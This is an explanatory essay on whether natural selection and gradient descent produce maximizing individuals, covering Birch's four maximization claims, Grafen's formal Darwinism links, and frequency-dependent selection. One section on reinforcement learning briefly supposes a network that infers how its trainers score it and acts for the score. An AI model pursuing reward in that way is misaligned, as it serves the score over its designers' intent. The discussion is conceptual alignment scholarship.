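# When selection produces individuals that maximize: formal Darwinism and gradient descent

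## What does it mean to say that selection or training produces a maximizer?

Through natural selection, heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Biologists often describe the results in terms of choice and purpose. They say, for example, that a bird "chooses" the clutch size that maximizes the number of young it raises. People talk in a similar way about gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to adjust artificial neural networks. When an engineer trains a network on a numerical score and the score goes up, people begin to say that the network is trying to maximize it.

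Both descriptions move from a fact about a process to a claim about what the process made. That step needs an argument, because a process can favour a quantity without producing anything that pursues it. A sieve that lets small pebbles through produces a pile of small pebbles, but the pebbles don't pursue smallness. Organisms and trained networks, unlike pebbles, behave, often in ways that look purposeful, so we can ask what, if anything, they maximize. The question is also easy to muddle. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, a review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, points out that popular accounts treat evolution itself as an agent, a "mother nature" who picks the best traits, and that people often describe individual animals in terms of interests and strategies too. One can think of an animal as a strategist without thinking of evolution as one, or vice versa.

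### The vocabulary of selection and of training

A gene can exist in several versions, called alleles. Humans and most other animals carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. An individual's genotype is the combination of alleles it carries. The Encyclopedia of Biodiversity (2001) defines phenotype as an individual's state with respect to some trait of interest, such as wing length or how readily it flees.

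LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter, defines the absolute fitness of a genotype as the expected number of offspring of an individual that has it, which depends on both survival and fertility. Because this is an expected number, identical twins have the same fitness even if one dies in a storm and the other raises ten young. Some models count gene copies passed on instead of offspring. Mean fitness is the average over the whole population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics*, natural selection occurs when some variants out-reproduce others because they are better adapted to the environment. If the differences are at least partly genetic, the genetic make-up of the population then changes.

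In machine learning, a neural network is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss is a number that measures how bad the outputs are. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment according to a policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The reward is the number that scores its behaviour. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a human expert gives positive rewards for desirable actions and negative rewards for undesirable ones. More often, a programmer writes a formula that computes the reward.

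The reward reaches the weights by way of a policy gradient, which in its basic form is

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here J is the policy's expected total reward, N is the number of practice episodes, Rᵢ is the total reward (the "return") of episode i, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to aₜ, the action it took at time t, in situation sₜ. The update pushes each action's log-probability in proportion to the return of its episode. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this makes actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable. The process changes one set of weights step by step, without any reproduction.

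### Four things that "maximizing fitness" can mean

Ecologists and population geneticists have disagreed for decades about whether natural selection maximizes fitness. Davies, Krebs and West write in their 2012 behavioural ecology textbook, "Individuals should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness." The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards wrote in 2007 that "hill-climbing metaphors are too crude" for the complexities of heredity. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher of biology Birch argues that the two sides often have different claims in mind. He distinguishes claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about the fitness of individuals, and claims about the equilibria of evolution from claims about its direction of change.

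| | At equilibrium | During change |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean fitness** | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum, so that any change in allele frequencies would lower it | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, natural selection reliably moves the population toward higher mean fitness |
| **Individual fitness** | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that maximizes its own fitness among the feasible ones | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, natural selection reliably moves the population toward a state in which every organism has such a phenotype |

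The top row comes from the landscape that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932, in which height stands for mean fitness and a population climbs toward the nearest peak. The bottom row is closer to economics, where a consumer picks the best option within a budget. For social behaviour, biologists replace individual fitness in that row with inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

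Birch explains in a companion essay, *Fitness maximization*, that none of the four claims entails any of the others. Populations might come to rest only at fitness peaks, yet selection might fail to bring them there, in which case MAX-A would hold and MAX-B would not. Or populations might climb whenever they move but stop before reaching a peak, which would make MAX-B true without MAX-A. The same reasoning separates MAX-C from MAX-D. Genetics separates the two rows, as a worked example can show.

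Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects its carrier against the disease, while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. As an illustration, suppose that fitness depends only on survival and that people mate at random. Suppose also that, from equal numbers of births, 100 people with one copy survive to adulthood for every 90 with no copy and 20 with two. Allele frequencies then stop changing when the sickle-cell allele makes up one ninth of all copies, because at that point the two alleles do equally well on average. About 79% of newborns then have no copy, 20% have one and 1% have two.

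Any shift away from one ninth would lower mean fitness, so this equilibrium is what MAX-A describes. But four in five people lack the best phenotype, so MAX-C fails. Selection cannot make everyone a carrier, because when two carriers have children, on average only half of the children are carriers. The model also distinguishes MAX-B from MAX-D. If the sickle-cell allele starts at a frequency of one half, half of all newborns are carriers, and selection reduces that share to a fifth. Mean fitness rises throughout, from 0.775 to 0.911 on a scale where a carrier has fitness 1.

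### Which sense ecologists use, and why geneticists doubt it

Behavioural ecologists mostly rely on MAX-C. They list the strategies available to an animal, ask which one would be rational if the animal's goal were to maximize its fitness (or inclusive fitness), and compare that strategy with what the animal does. For most traits in most species, nobody has the genetic data that a full model would need, so ecologists bet that they can explain the trait without it. The biologist Alan Grafen named this bet the "phenotypic gambit" in 1984.

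Population geneticists have good grounds for distrusting the gambit, though many of their best-known results bear on the mean-fitness claims. Mean fitness rises reliably, and stable equilibria are maxima, in models with a single gene, random mating, fitness that does not depend on how common each type is, and selection on survival only. Neither result is guaranteed without these assumptions. In 1964, P. A. P. Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness falls over time under selection alone. Sexual reproduction shuffles the genes, so an allele that helped a parent can end up in a combination that harms the child. When a type's fitness depends on how common the types are (frequency dependence), an allele can spread even though this makes everyone worse off, and a population can settle where mean fitness is at a minimum.

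Birch concludes, rightly I think on the evidence here, that R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) does not defend MAX-B against such cases. The theorem equates the rate of increase in mean fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is never negative. But on the reading that makes the theorem exactly true, which George Price proposed in 1972, this increase is only the part of the total change that would have occurred if each allele's average effect on fitness had stayed constant. Average effects often change, and selection itself is often the cause.

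MAX-C escapes some of these objections, because a population can sit far below its best possible mean fitness while each organism still does the best it can given what the others do. The sickle-cell case is harder. The usual defence is that the equilibrium is stable only until a mutation turns up that gives malaria resistance in one copy without causing anaemia in two, since such a mutation would spread. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic detail, before it reaches a final stop where phenotypes are optimal. Whether a real population gets that far depends on how often useful mutations arise and how long the environment stays the same, which are empirical questions that a theorem cannot settle. Birch therefore treats the phenotypic gambit as a good way to generate hypotheses, but holds that biologists should not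 count those hypotheses as knowledge until they know the genetics of the trait.

### Scoring highly, behaving as if, and aiming at

All four of these senses leave out what goes on inside an organism. To compare organisms with trained networks, it helps to separate three claims that one might make about any individual that selection or training has produced:

- It *scores highly*: it has more of the selected quantity than its rivals or predecessors had.
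- It *behaves as if* it were maximizing the quantity: its behaviour is what a maximizer of that quantity would choose from a stated set of options.
- It *aims at* the quantity: the quantity, or some internal estimate of it, steers its choices, so that its behaviour follows the quantity even where the usual accompaniments are missing.

The as-if claim means little until someone specifies the quantity and the options, because any behaviour maximizes something over some set of alternatives. Once they are specified, the claim can be useful whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the general method the intentional stance, and *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* quotes his recipe, which is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will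 act accordingly.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random new direction. When its receptors detect a rising concentration of certain nutrients, it tumbles less often, so it drifts toward food. Where food is patchy, a cell with this mechanism will tend to leave more descendants than one that tumbles at a constant rate, which is all that scoring highly requires. The cell also behaves as if it were maximizing its fitness, relative to a list of tumbling rules it could feasibly have, if its actual rule gives the most expected offspring of any on the list. If the list included a better rule, this as-if claim would be false, even though the cell would still outscore its constant-rate rivals. In neither case does the cell aim at fitness, because its mechanism responds to chemicals and doesn't keep track of descendants.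 A useless chemical that triggered the same receptors would attract the cell just as well.

A small trained network shows the same gap. For *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), researchers trained a network on the cart-pole task, a standard exercise in which a controller moves a cart so as to keep a pole balanced on it. The network receives observations of the task as its input. Its output is the mean and the spread of a probability distribution, from which the program draws the next action. The loss is

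L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ) R̂ₜ,

where p(aₜ) is the probability of the action taken at time t and R̂ₜ is based on the rewards that came after it, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. (A reward a hundred steps away thus counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.) Lowering this loss makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

If training succeeds, the network scores highly. If no other feasible policy would earn a higher expected return, the network also behaves as if it were maximizing return. But the reward affects the network only through the loss, which changes the weights during training and is not one of the network's inputs. Deleting the reward calculation after training would not change the network's outputs for the same observations. There is no reason to suppose that such a controller aims at reward rather than simply responding to the state of the cart and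 the pole.

A larger network that never receives its reward as an input could still, in principle, work out from other inputs how its trainers score it and choose actions for their effect on the score. The training formula is compatible with networks that do this and networks that don't. Aiming at a quantity also doesn't guarantee having much of it, since a person may want as many children as possible and have none.

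### Where the theorems and the alignment dispute fall

The biological theorems concern the as-if claim. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), Grafen aims to connect the mechanical processes of population genetics with the *appearance* of design, and explicitly treats the maximizing individual as an analogy. In *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (2014), Lehmann and Rousset likewise look for conditions under which individuals "can be regarded as" fitness-maximizing agents. Critics of this work mostly contest the same claim. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar objects that under frequency-dependent selection mean fitness is typically not at a maximum, and that it is implausible that selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness. Answering that objection would not require evidence about an animal's mental processes.

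The dispute in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, is mainly about whether trained agents aim at reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will not in general produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task done to the task done without reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. Ordinary training may never present a choice between the two outcomes, so a policy can earn the highest possible reward throughout training without showing which it would choose. Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but denies that this alone shows what the trained agent values. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees, arguing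 that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

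## What did Grafen's formal Darwinism prove about individuals?

Darwin argued that the mechanical processes of inheritance and unequal reproduction can produce organisms that look designed. Twentieth-century population geneticists wrote equations for these processes, while other biologists used optimization and game theory from economics to analyse the apparent design. Proofs connected the two approaches in particular cases, but there was no general proof. In 1999 Grafen observed that the theory of evolutionarily stable strategies (strategies that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses them) "simply assumes that some quantity is maximized by each individual".

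Grafen wanted to prove as much of that assumption as possible. According to *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008), however, most mathematical opinion since the late 1950s has been that selection does not usefully optimize fitness under any definition.

### Why rising mean fitness was the wrong thing to prove

Fisher believed that his fundamental theorem had already established a maximization principle. The sickle-cell population shows how much the theorem covers. With a carrier's fitness set at 1, people with no copy of the allele have fitness 0.9 and people with two copies have fitness 0.2. Fisher's "average effect" is roughly the change in fitness from replacing one allele with the other in a randomly chosen person. Replacing a normal copy with a sickle-cell copy adds 0.1 if the person's other copy is normal and subtracts 0.8 if the other copy is sickle-cell.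 If the two alleles again start out equally common, these cases are equally likely, and the average effect is a loss of 0.35.

One generation of selection lowers the allele's frequency from 0.5 to 0.387. If the average effect had stayed at a loss of 0.35, mean fitness would have risen by 2 × 0.113 × 0.35, or 0.079, with the 2 included because everyone has two copies of the gene. In the version of Fisher's theorem for separate generations, this increase equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. The additive genetic variance is the variance there would be if each allele added its average effect. Here it is 0.06125, and 0.06125/0.775 is 0.079. But mean fitness rises by only 0.068, from 0.775 to 0.843. As the sickle-cell allele gets rarer, a larger share of its copies are in carriers, where they raise fitness, so the average effect shrinks to a loss of 0.25.

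When the sickle-cell allele is at its equilibrium frequency of one ninth, replacing a normal allele with a sickle-cell allele adds 0.1 to fitness with probability 8/9 and subtracts 0.8 with probability 1/9, so the average effect is zero. Mean fitness is 0.9 + 0.2q − 0.9q², where q is the frequency of the sickle-cell allele, and it reaches its maximum of about 0.91 at this equilibrium. The additive genetic variance is zero there, even though individual fitness ranges from 0.2 to 1.

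Biologists disagree about what the partial change in Fisher's theorem means. According to Birch, the population geneticist Warren Ewens interprets it as the part of the change that one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. Grafen sides with Fisher and regards it as the part that matters for design, because the other causes of change in fitness between generations do not tend to improve anything.

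Mean fitness rises in the sickle-cell case, but in Moran's two-gene model it falls, and the population settles far from any peak. Moran took this to discredit the whole idea of a fitness landscape. A simpler example shows how reshuffling genes can lower mean fitness. An organism carries a single copy of each gene. The combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, and the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have fitness 0.6. If half the population is AB and half is ab, mean fitness is 1. Under random mating, half of all matings pair an AB with an ab, and if the genes separate freely, half the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation therefore has fitness 0.6, and mean fitness drops to 0.9. No allele has changed in frequency, so the partial change in Fisher's theorem is zero.

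Grafen argues that mean fitness is the wrong quantity, even in the special cases where it does rise. If maximizing mean fitness were written as a choice problem, the chooser would have to pick a set of genotype frequencies for the whole population, and no animal has that choice. Biologists who study behaviour have in mind an animal that picks a clutch size, say, from those that its body and its information allow. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen (2014) adds that the standard tools of dynamical systems theory do not represent what a biologist means by fitness maximization either. These tools include Lyapunov functions, which can move in only one direction as a system changes, and gradient functions, whose slope gives the direction of change.

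This means Moran's model is not a counterexample, but a proof of the biologist's claim still needs some account of gene frequencies. The claim that selection *leads* organisms to act as if maximizing fitness is a claim about how populations change. Grafen took his account from an equation that George Price published in 1970.

### The Price equation

Let pᵢ be the frequency of some allele within parent i, so that in a species with two copies of each gene pᵢ is 0, ½ or 1. Let wᵢ be the number of parent i's successful gametes, meaning the eggs or sperm that end up in offspring, and let pᵢ + Δpᵢ be the allele's frequency among those gametes. The allele's frequency in the next generation is then

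p′ = Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ + Δpᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Write E for an average over parents, with w̄ and p̄ for the averages of wᵢ and pᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the number of parents gives w̄p′ = E(wᵢpᵢ) + E(wᵢΔpᵢ). Subtracting w̄p̄ from both sides gives

w̄(p′ − p̄) = [E(wᵢpᵢ) − w̄p̄] + E(wᵢΔpᵢ).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of wᵢ and pᵢ, so

p′ − p̄ = [Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢΔpᵢ)] / w̄.

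According to the Price equation, an allele spreads to the extent that its bearers leave more gametes than others do, with a correction for any difference between the parents' genes and those they pass on.

Suppose half of an asexual population has a certain allele and half lacks it. Each organism with the allele leaves three offspring, and each one without it leaves one. Mean offspring number, w̄, is 2. The average of wᵢpᵢ is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/2 = 1.5, and w̄p̄ is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the covariance of wᵢ and pᵢ is 0.5. Dividing by w̄ gives a change in allele frequency of 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. Counting the offspring directly gives the same answer, because three of every four have the allele.

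If mutation destroys the allele in one of the three offspring, Δpᵢ is −⅓ for the fertile type and E(wᵢΔpᵢ) is −0.5, so the two terms cancel. The allele's frequency stays at 0.5 even though its bearers have more offspring. Grafen's proofs need assumptions that remove the E(wᵢΔpᵢ) term.

The equation holds for every allele and for any weighted sum of allele frequencies, no matter how many genes affect a trait or how they interact. That generality comes with a limitation, which Grafen calls dynamic insufficiency. The equation gives the next generation's average but not how its alleles combine into individuals, so nobody can apply it again to get the generation after that.

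### Adding what an individual could have done

The Price equation also takes offspring numbers as given. It has no place for what a parent might have done instead, and without alternatives there is no sense in which a parent did its best. Grafen supplied the alternatives by means of an optimization programme, a format he borrowed from economics:

maximize g(x), choosing x from the set X.

Here X is the set of feasible phenotypes and g, the maximand, assigns a number to each. A solution is a phenotype x* in X such that g(x*) ≥ g(x) for every x in X. Writing down such a programme doesn't commit us to claiming that any animal solves it, so we can still ask when animals do.

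Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, built up the optimization programme in stages. Chance affects how many offspring an individual leaves, so the individual maximizes an expected value. It can also respond to cues, within limits. For example, a stag may be able to change its daily feeding pattern after a rainy summer, but not the size of its skeleton. By the final stage, an individual that solves the programme behaves as statistics textbooks recommend, using each cue to update the probabilities of the outcomes.

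The quantity maximized is the individual's expected *relative* number of successful gametes. This is the individual's number divided by the population average in the same conditions, then averaged over all the conditions that might arise. (Where individuals differ in how many copies of each gene they carry, one also divides by that number of copies.) Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and nearly everyone leaves ten offspring in a good year and one in a bad year. A rare type leaves 14 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one. It has more offspring on average, 7.25 against 5.5, but its average relative to the population is (1.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.95, so it tends to decline. As Grafen had explained in 1999, an extra offspring counts for more when there are few others. One offspring in a population of ten is a larger share of the total than a thousand in a population of a million.

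### The four links

Two definitions connect the programme to the Price equation. There is *scope for selection* if some possible allele would have an expected change in frequency. There is *potential for positive selection* in relation to X if X contains a phenotype that selection would have favoured had it been present. Both refer only to changes in gene frequency. Grafen then proved four statements:

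1. If every individual has a phenotype that solves the programme, there is no scope for selection and no potential for positive selection.
2. If all individuals do equally well but X contains something better, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for positive selection.
3. If some individuals do better than others, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in every allele's frequency equals its covariance with the value of the maximand that individuals attain.
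4. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, every individual has a phenotype that solves the programme.

The proofs are short because the maximand value an individual attains is the same number that appears in the covariance. For example, suppose the birds in a large population can lay four, five or six eggs and raise an average of 2, 3 or 2.5 young respectively. We can keep the arithmetic easy by assuming that offspring inherit their mother's clutch size exactly.

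If every bird lays five eggs, all have the same expected fitness. No allele can covary with fitness when fitness is constant, so no allele's frequency is expected to change. If a few birds laid four or six eggs instead, they would do worse than the rest, so neither alternative could spread. If every bird lays four eggs, allele frequencies are again not expected to change, but birds that laid five would have one and a half times the average success, and their clutch size would spread. If half lay four and half lay five, their relative fitnesses are 0.8 and 1.2. The covariance between laying five and relative fitness is 0.1, so the five-egg type goes from 50% to 60%. Whenever fitness varies, there is scope for selection, because one can imagine an allele whose frequency in each individual rises with that individual's fitness, and such an allele must increase.

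The fourth statement goes the other way, from genes to design. If no possible allele has an expected change in frequency, everyone must have equal fitness, since otherwise the imagined allele would have one. If no phenotype in X would spread either, nothing in X is better than what everyone already has, so everyone has a best phenotype. Birch notes that the first three statements together imply this one. They cover every possible case, and scope and potential are both absent only when everyone is optimal.

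Grafen concedes that readers who already think in terms of optimization may find these results obvious, but his aim was to derive them without assuming that selection optimizes anything. The results also imply, as models of a single trait cannot, that the same maximand applies to every trait that genes influence, however many genes are involved. Grafen therefore expects an animal's liver, kidneys, heart and brain to work together as if they had a common goal.

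### What the proofs assume

Most of the assumptions either make the correction term in the Price equation average to zero or allow a single optimization programme to represent a whole population.

- *No mutation and fair meiosis.* Each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of entering a given gamete. Some alleles break this rule and get into more than half of the gametes, which lets them spread without helping their bearers.
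- *One pattern of inheritance.* All the genes under consideration pass from parent to offspring in the same way. Genes on the Y chromosome, which only males transmit, would need a different maximand from genes that both sexes transmit.
- *The same problem for everyone.* Grafen calls this pairwise exchangeability: swapping the luck of any two individuals leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Lightning may kill one animal and spare another, provided that both ran the same risk. The assumption excludes populations in which some individuals start life with better parental care or a better cultural inheritance.
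- *No effect of one individual's phenotype on another's success.* This rules out social interaction and frequency dependence. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to interactions between relatives, with inclusive fitness as the maximand.

The model also has non-overlapping generations. Some of the results require either an infinite population or one in which everyone has the same phenotype, because in a small, varied population each individual noticeably affects the average the model compares it to.

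Grafen assumed nothing about the number of genes, their interactions, their positions on the chromosomes or how individuals pair up to mate. The proofs therefore cover the sickle-cell case. Sarkar based his objection on frequency-dependent selection, which the proofs don't cover, so the objection limits where the theorem applies but doesn't refute it.

### Optimal populations that don't stay optimal

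Grafen tested the links on the sickle-cell equilibrium, and they hold. Individuals differ in fitness at this equilibrium, so each allele's expected change should equal its covariance with fitness. For the sickle-cell allele among newborns, the average of wᵢpᵢ and the product of mean fitness and allele frequency are both 0.101, so the covariance is zero and the allele's frequency doesn't change.

Yet by Grafen's definition there is scope for selection at this equilibrium, because the definition counts *possible* alleles. If every carrier had two copies of an imaginary allele and nobody else had any, its frequency would rise from 19.8% to 21.7% in a generation. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, call this reading "slightly peculiar" and show that Grafen's claim that differences in fitness always create scope for selection depends on it.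 The claim would be false if the definition counted only the alleles that the population really has. They point out that Grafen's 2014 restatement leaves the claim out and keeps only the equation between changes in allele frequency and covariances.

Birch's main objection builds on the sickle-cell case. Behavioural ecologists want to know whether individuals are optimal when a population is at a stable equilibrium. The links instead show whether individuals are optimal when there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, which is a different condition. The sickle-cell equilibrium is stable although both scope and potential are present, and a population can lack both and still be about to change.

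Suppose everyone carries exactly one sickle-cell allele. All have fitness 1, the highest available, so there is no scope for selection and no potential for positive selection, as the links require. But when carriers have children together, a quarter of the children have no copy of the allele and another quarter have two. Mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.775 in a single generation, and selection then takes the population to its usual equilibrium, where four in five individuals are suboptimal. This happens without mutation, unfair meiosis or social interaction, and Grafen's four statements remain true throughout.

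Grafen had already published a similar example in 2002, in which two types of homozygote (individuals with two identical copies of a gene) are both optimal but their hybrid offspring are not. In his defence, he argued that mating and the shuffling of genes change genotype frequencies in such cases but contribute nothing to design, so a formal version of Darwin's argument can leave them out. That is reasonable if the aim is to isolate what selection contributes. It is less useful to an ecologist who wants to predict what actual animals will be like, because mating and shuffling also affect which genes they inherit.

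Birch also denies that the links show selection moving populations toward individual optimality. He cites populations with rock-paper-scissors dynamics, in which each type replaces the one before and no improvement accumulates. This requires fitness to depend on how common each type is, which the 2002 proofs exclude, so the example isn't decisive against them. The sickle-cell population is better evidence, because selection reduces the share of carriers from a half to a fifth within Grafen's assumptions.

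### Could mutation remove the obstacle?

On Hammerstein's streetcar theory, the sickle-cell equilibrium is only a temporary stop. If a mutation gave everyone who had it, in one copy or two, the full fitness of a sickle-cell carrier, its bearers would have fitness 1 in a population that averages 0.911. While rare, the mutation would grow by nearly 10% per generation, going from one copy in a million to one in a hundred in about a hundred generations. Once it had replaced the other alleles, everyone would have the best phenotype and pass it on reliably.

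Birch points out that Grafen cannot use this argument with his current proofs, because they assume that there is no mutation. Without mutation, the sickle-cell equilibrium is as permanent as any other. Grafen suggests that a realistically small mutation rate would hardly disturb the results. That is plausible for the links themselves, which concern change over one generation. But in Hammerstein's streetcar theory, rare mutations move a population from one equilibrium to another over thousands of generations, and a model without mutation cannot represent that process.

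Even with mutation, a population may take too long to reach the optimum. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who derived related long-run results, expect a species that has just colonized a new habitat to be near its short-term equilibrium. The hundred generations in the example are about 2,500 years for humans, not counting the time before a suitable mutation arises and escapes early loss by chance. Long-established traits under steady selection are thus the best candidates for individual optimality.

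### What the links are good for

Grafen wrote in 2008 that his proofs do not show when, or even whether, one should expect individuals to be optimal, and that such conclusions would need further assumptions about dynamics. He still thought the results suggested that populations at equilibrium would be at or near individual optimality much of the time.

The proofs don't support that suggestion. Okasha and Paternotte argue that an ecologist who assumes optimal behaviour is also assuming that developmental constraints leave plenty of variation for selection to work on, and that the genetics will let the best phenotype take over. Grafen's links hold however small the set X is and whatever the genetics, so they would still hold if both assumptions were usually false. Okasha and Paternotte allow that the success of research that assumes optimality is some evidence that the assumptions are often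 true. But that evidence comes from the field, and the theorem doesn't add to it.

Grafen replied in 2014, in effect, that cases like sickle-cell anaemia are exceptional, and that in such cases some of the links hold only trivially, because their "if" clauses are false. Okasha and Paternotte answer that some links hold trivially in every population. The first three links begin with "everyone is optimal", "everyone is equal but not optimal" and "individuals differ". Exactly one of these is true at any time, so the other two links hold trivially.

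The proofs are more successful as a theory of what fitness *is*. Biologists have long argued over how to define the word, and Okasha and Paternotte suggest treating the links as conditions that any good definition must meet. The link between allele changes and covariances alone fixes the maximand almost completely. Suppose two quantities both had the right covariance with every possible allele. Their difference would covary with no allele, so it would have to be the same for every individual. The two quantities would then differ only by a constant and rank phenotypes identically. Biologists have also long disputed which kind of average matters when the environment varies, and this result gives a principled reason to choose the arithmetic average of relative success.

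Later work by Grafen's group extended the results to more kinds of population. A second 2006 paper allowed for offspring of different classes, such as males and females or large and small, and weighted each by its reproductive value, a measure of how much it contributes to the gene pool of distant generations. Batty, Crewe, Grafen and colleagues (2014), in *Foundations of a mathematical theory of darwinism*, presented the project to mathematicians and covered overlapping generations, though still without social interactions. Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen, in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, added random environments in which the mix of classes keeps fluctuating. They found that, with fitness suitably defined, selection acts only through the arithmetic expectation of fitness, although earlier studies had made selection look complicated under such conditions.

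Grafen (2019), in *Should we ask for more than consistency of Darwinism with Mendelism?*, reviewed the project without mathematics and described Fisher's theorem as Fisher's own formal Darwinism project. Grafen's links improve on that theorem by dealing with uncertainty and with individuals who have alternatives. However, Fisher's theorem shows that mean fitness would be sure to rise if average effects stayed constant, whereas the links give no condition under which individuals would become optimal.

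Frequency dependence, where an individual's success depends on what others do, has been harder to accommodate because the best phenotype can change as the population evolves, and a phenotype is optimal only relative to a particular mix of others. The 2006 extension to relatives did not cover frequency dependence, and Birch in 2016 called it "largely unfinished business".

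## What is maximized when fitness depends on what others do?

In his 2002 proofs, Grafen assumes that no individual's phenotype affects another's success. Real animals routinely affect each other's success. They compete for food and catch each other's diseases, and a rare kind of prey may escape predators that are searching for a common one. In *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection* (2020), Bourrat follows the biologist John Maynard Smith in arguing that such situations are too common to treat as exceptions.

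When fitness depends on what others do, the peaks of Wright's landscape move as the population climbs, because selection changes the mix of types. In a lecture on evolution in ecological communities, Dieckmann (2015) called the picture of a climb up a fixed landscape "attractively simple, but essentially wrong".

### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith's hawk-dove game is the standard example. Two animals, drawn at random from a large population, compete for a prize worth 2 units of fitness. Two doves split it. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, which retreats unhurt. Two hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that reduces its fitness by 4, so a hawk's average payoff against another hawk is (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Each animal's number of offspring is a baseline plus its payoff, and offspring inherit their parent's type.

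| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| a dove | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the population plays hawk, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. Hawks do better when a tenth of the population plays hawk (1.7 to 0.9), and doves do better when nine tenths do (0.1 to −0.7). The two payoffs are equal when half the population plays hawk, and selection moves the population there from either side. Each type then earns 0.5, although everyone would earn 1 if everyone played dove.

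The population therefore does best when all its members are doves, but this state doesn't last, because a lone hawk among doves earns 2. At the half-and-half equilibrium, no animal could do better by switching, so each is playing a *best response* to the rest. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, argues that adaptation should mean playing a best response when fitness depends on others.

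A best response can be a weak maximum, with other strategies doing equally well. At the equilibrium, a hawk that switched to dove would still earn 0.5, and so would an animal that tossed a coin before every contest to decide which to play. The population stays at half hawks and half doves because selection reverses shifts away from that mix. If hawks rise to 55%, they earn 0.35 and doves earn 0.45, so hawks decline again.

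Suppose instead that an injury reduces the payoff by only 1. Two fighting hawks now average 0.5 each, so a hawk does better than a dove against either type, and selection takes the population to all hawks. Each animal earns 0.5, as before, which is half of what it would earn if all were doves. Yet each is at a strict individual maximum, because switching to dove would cut its payoff to 0.

Something like the original game occurs in the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. As Okasha describes it, red-headed birds fight harder for nesting cavities, while black-headed birds raise larger broods. Each type does better when it is rare, and black-headed birds outnumber red-headed ones by about three to one.

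### When selection still has a fixed target

Selection sometimes maximizes a fixed quantity even when individuals affect one another's success. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) worked out the exact conditions for this in *When does evolution optimize?*

The long-run growth rate of a rare type with strategy X in environment E is written ρ(X, E). The environment includes everything outside the individual that affects it, including other members of its species. A resident population with strategy X creates its own environment, E_X. Once its numbers settle, the population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so ρ(X, E_X) = 0. A mutant with strategy Y can invade if ρ(Y, E_X) is positive, which is why biologists call ρ invasion fitness.

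Every established population therefore has an invasion fitness of zero in its own environment, however long selection has been at work. If selection is maximizing anything, it has to be something else. Metz and colleagues define an *optimization principle* as a function ψ of the strategy that evolution maximizes whatever restrictions one places on the available strategies. Their theorem says that such a function exists if and only if there are functions ψ and φ for which

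sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

Only the sign matters because it decides whether a mutant can invade. Applying the condition to the residents shows why it is sufficient. Their growth rate is zero, so φ(E_X) = −ψ(X). A mutant Y among them grows if ψ(Y) + φ(E_X) is positive, that is, if ψ(Y) is greater than ψ(X). Every successful invader therefore has a higher ψ than the type it invades, and no other type can invade the one with the highest ψ.

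The condition is also necessary. An optimization principle must work even when only two strategies are available, so ψ must rank the winner of every two-way contest above the loser. Setting φ(E_X) equal to −ψ(X) then gives the required form. *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011) says that models with this property provide an absolute measure of fitness.

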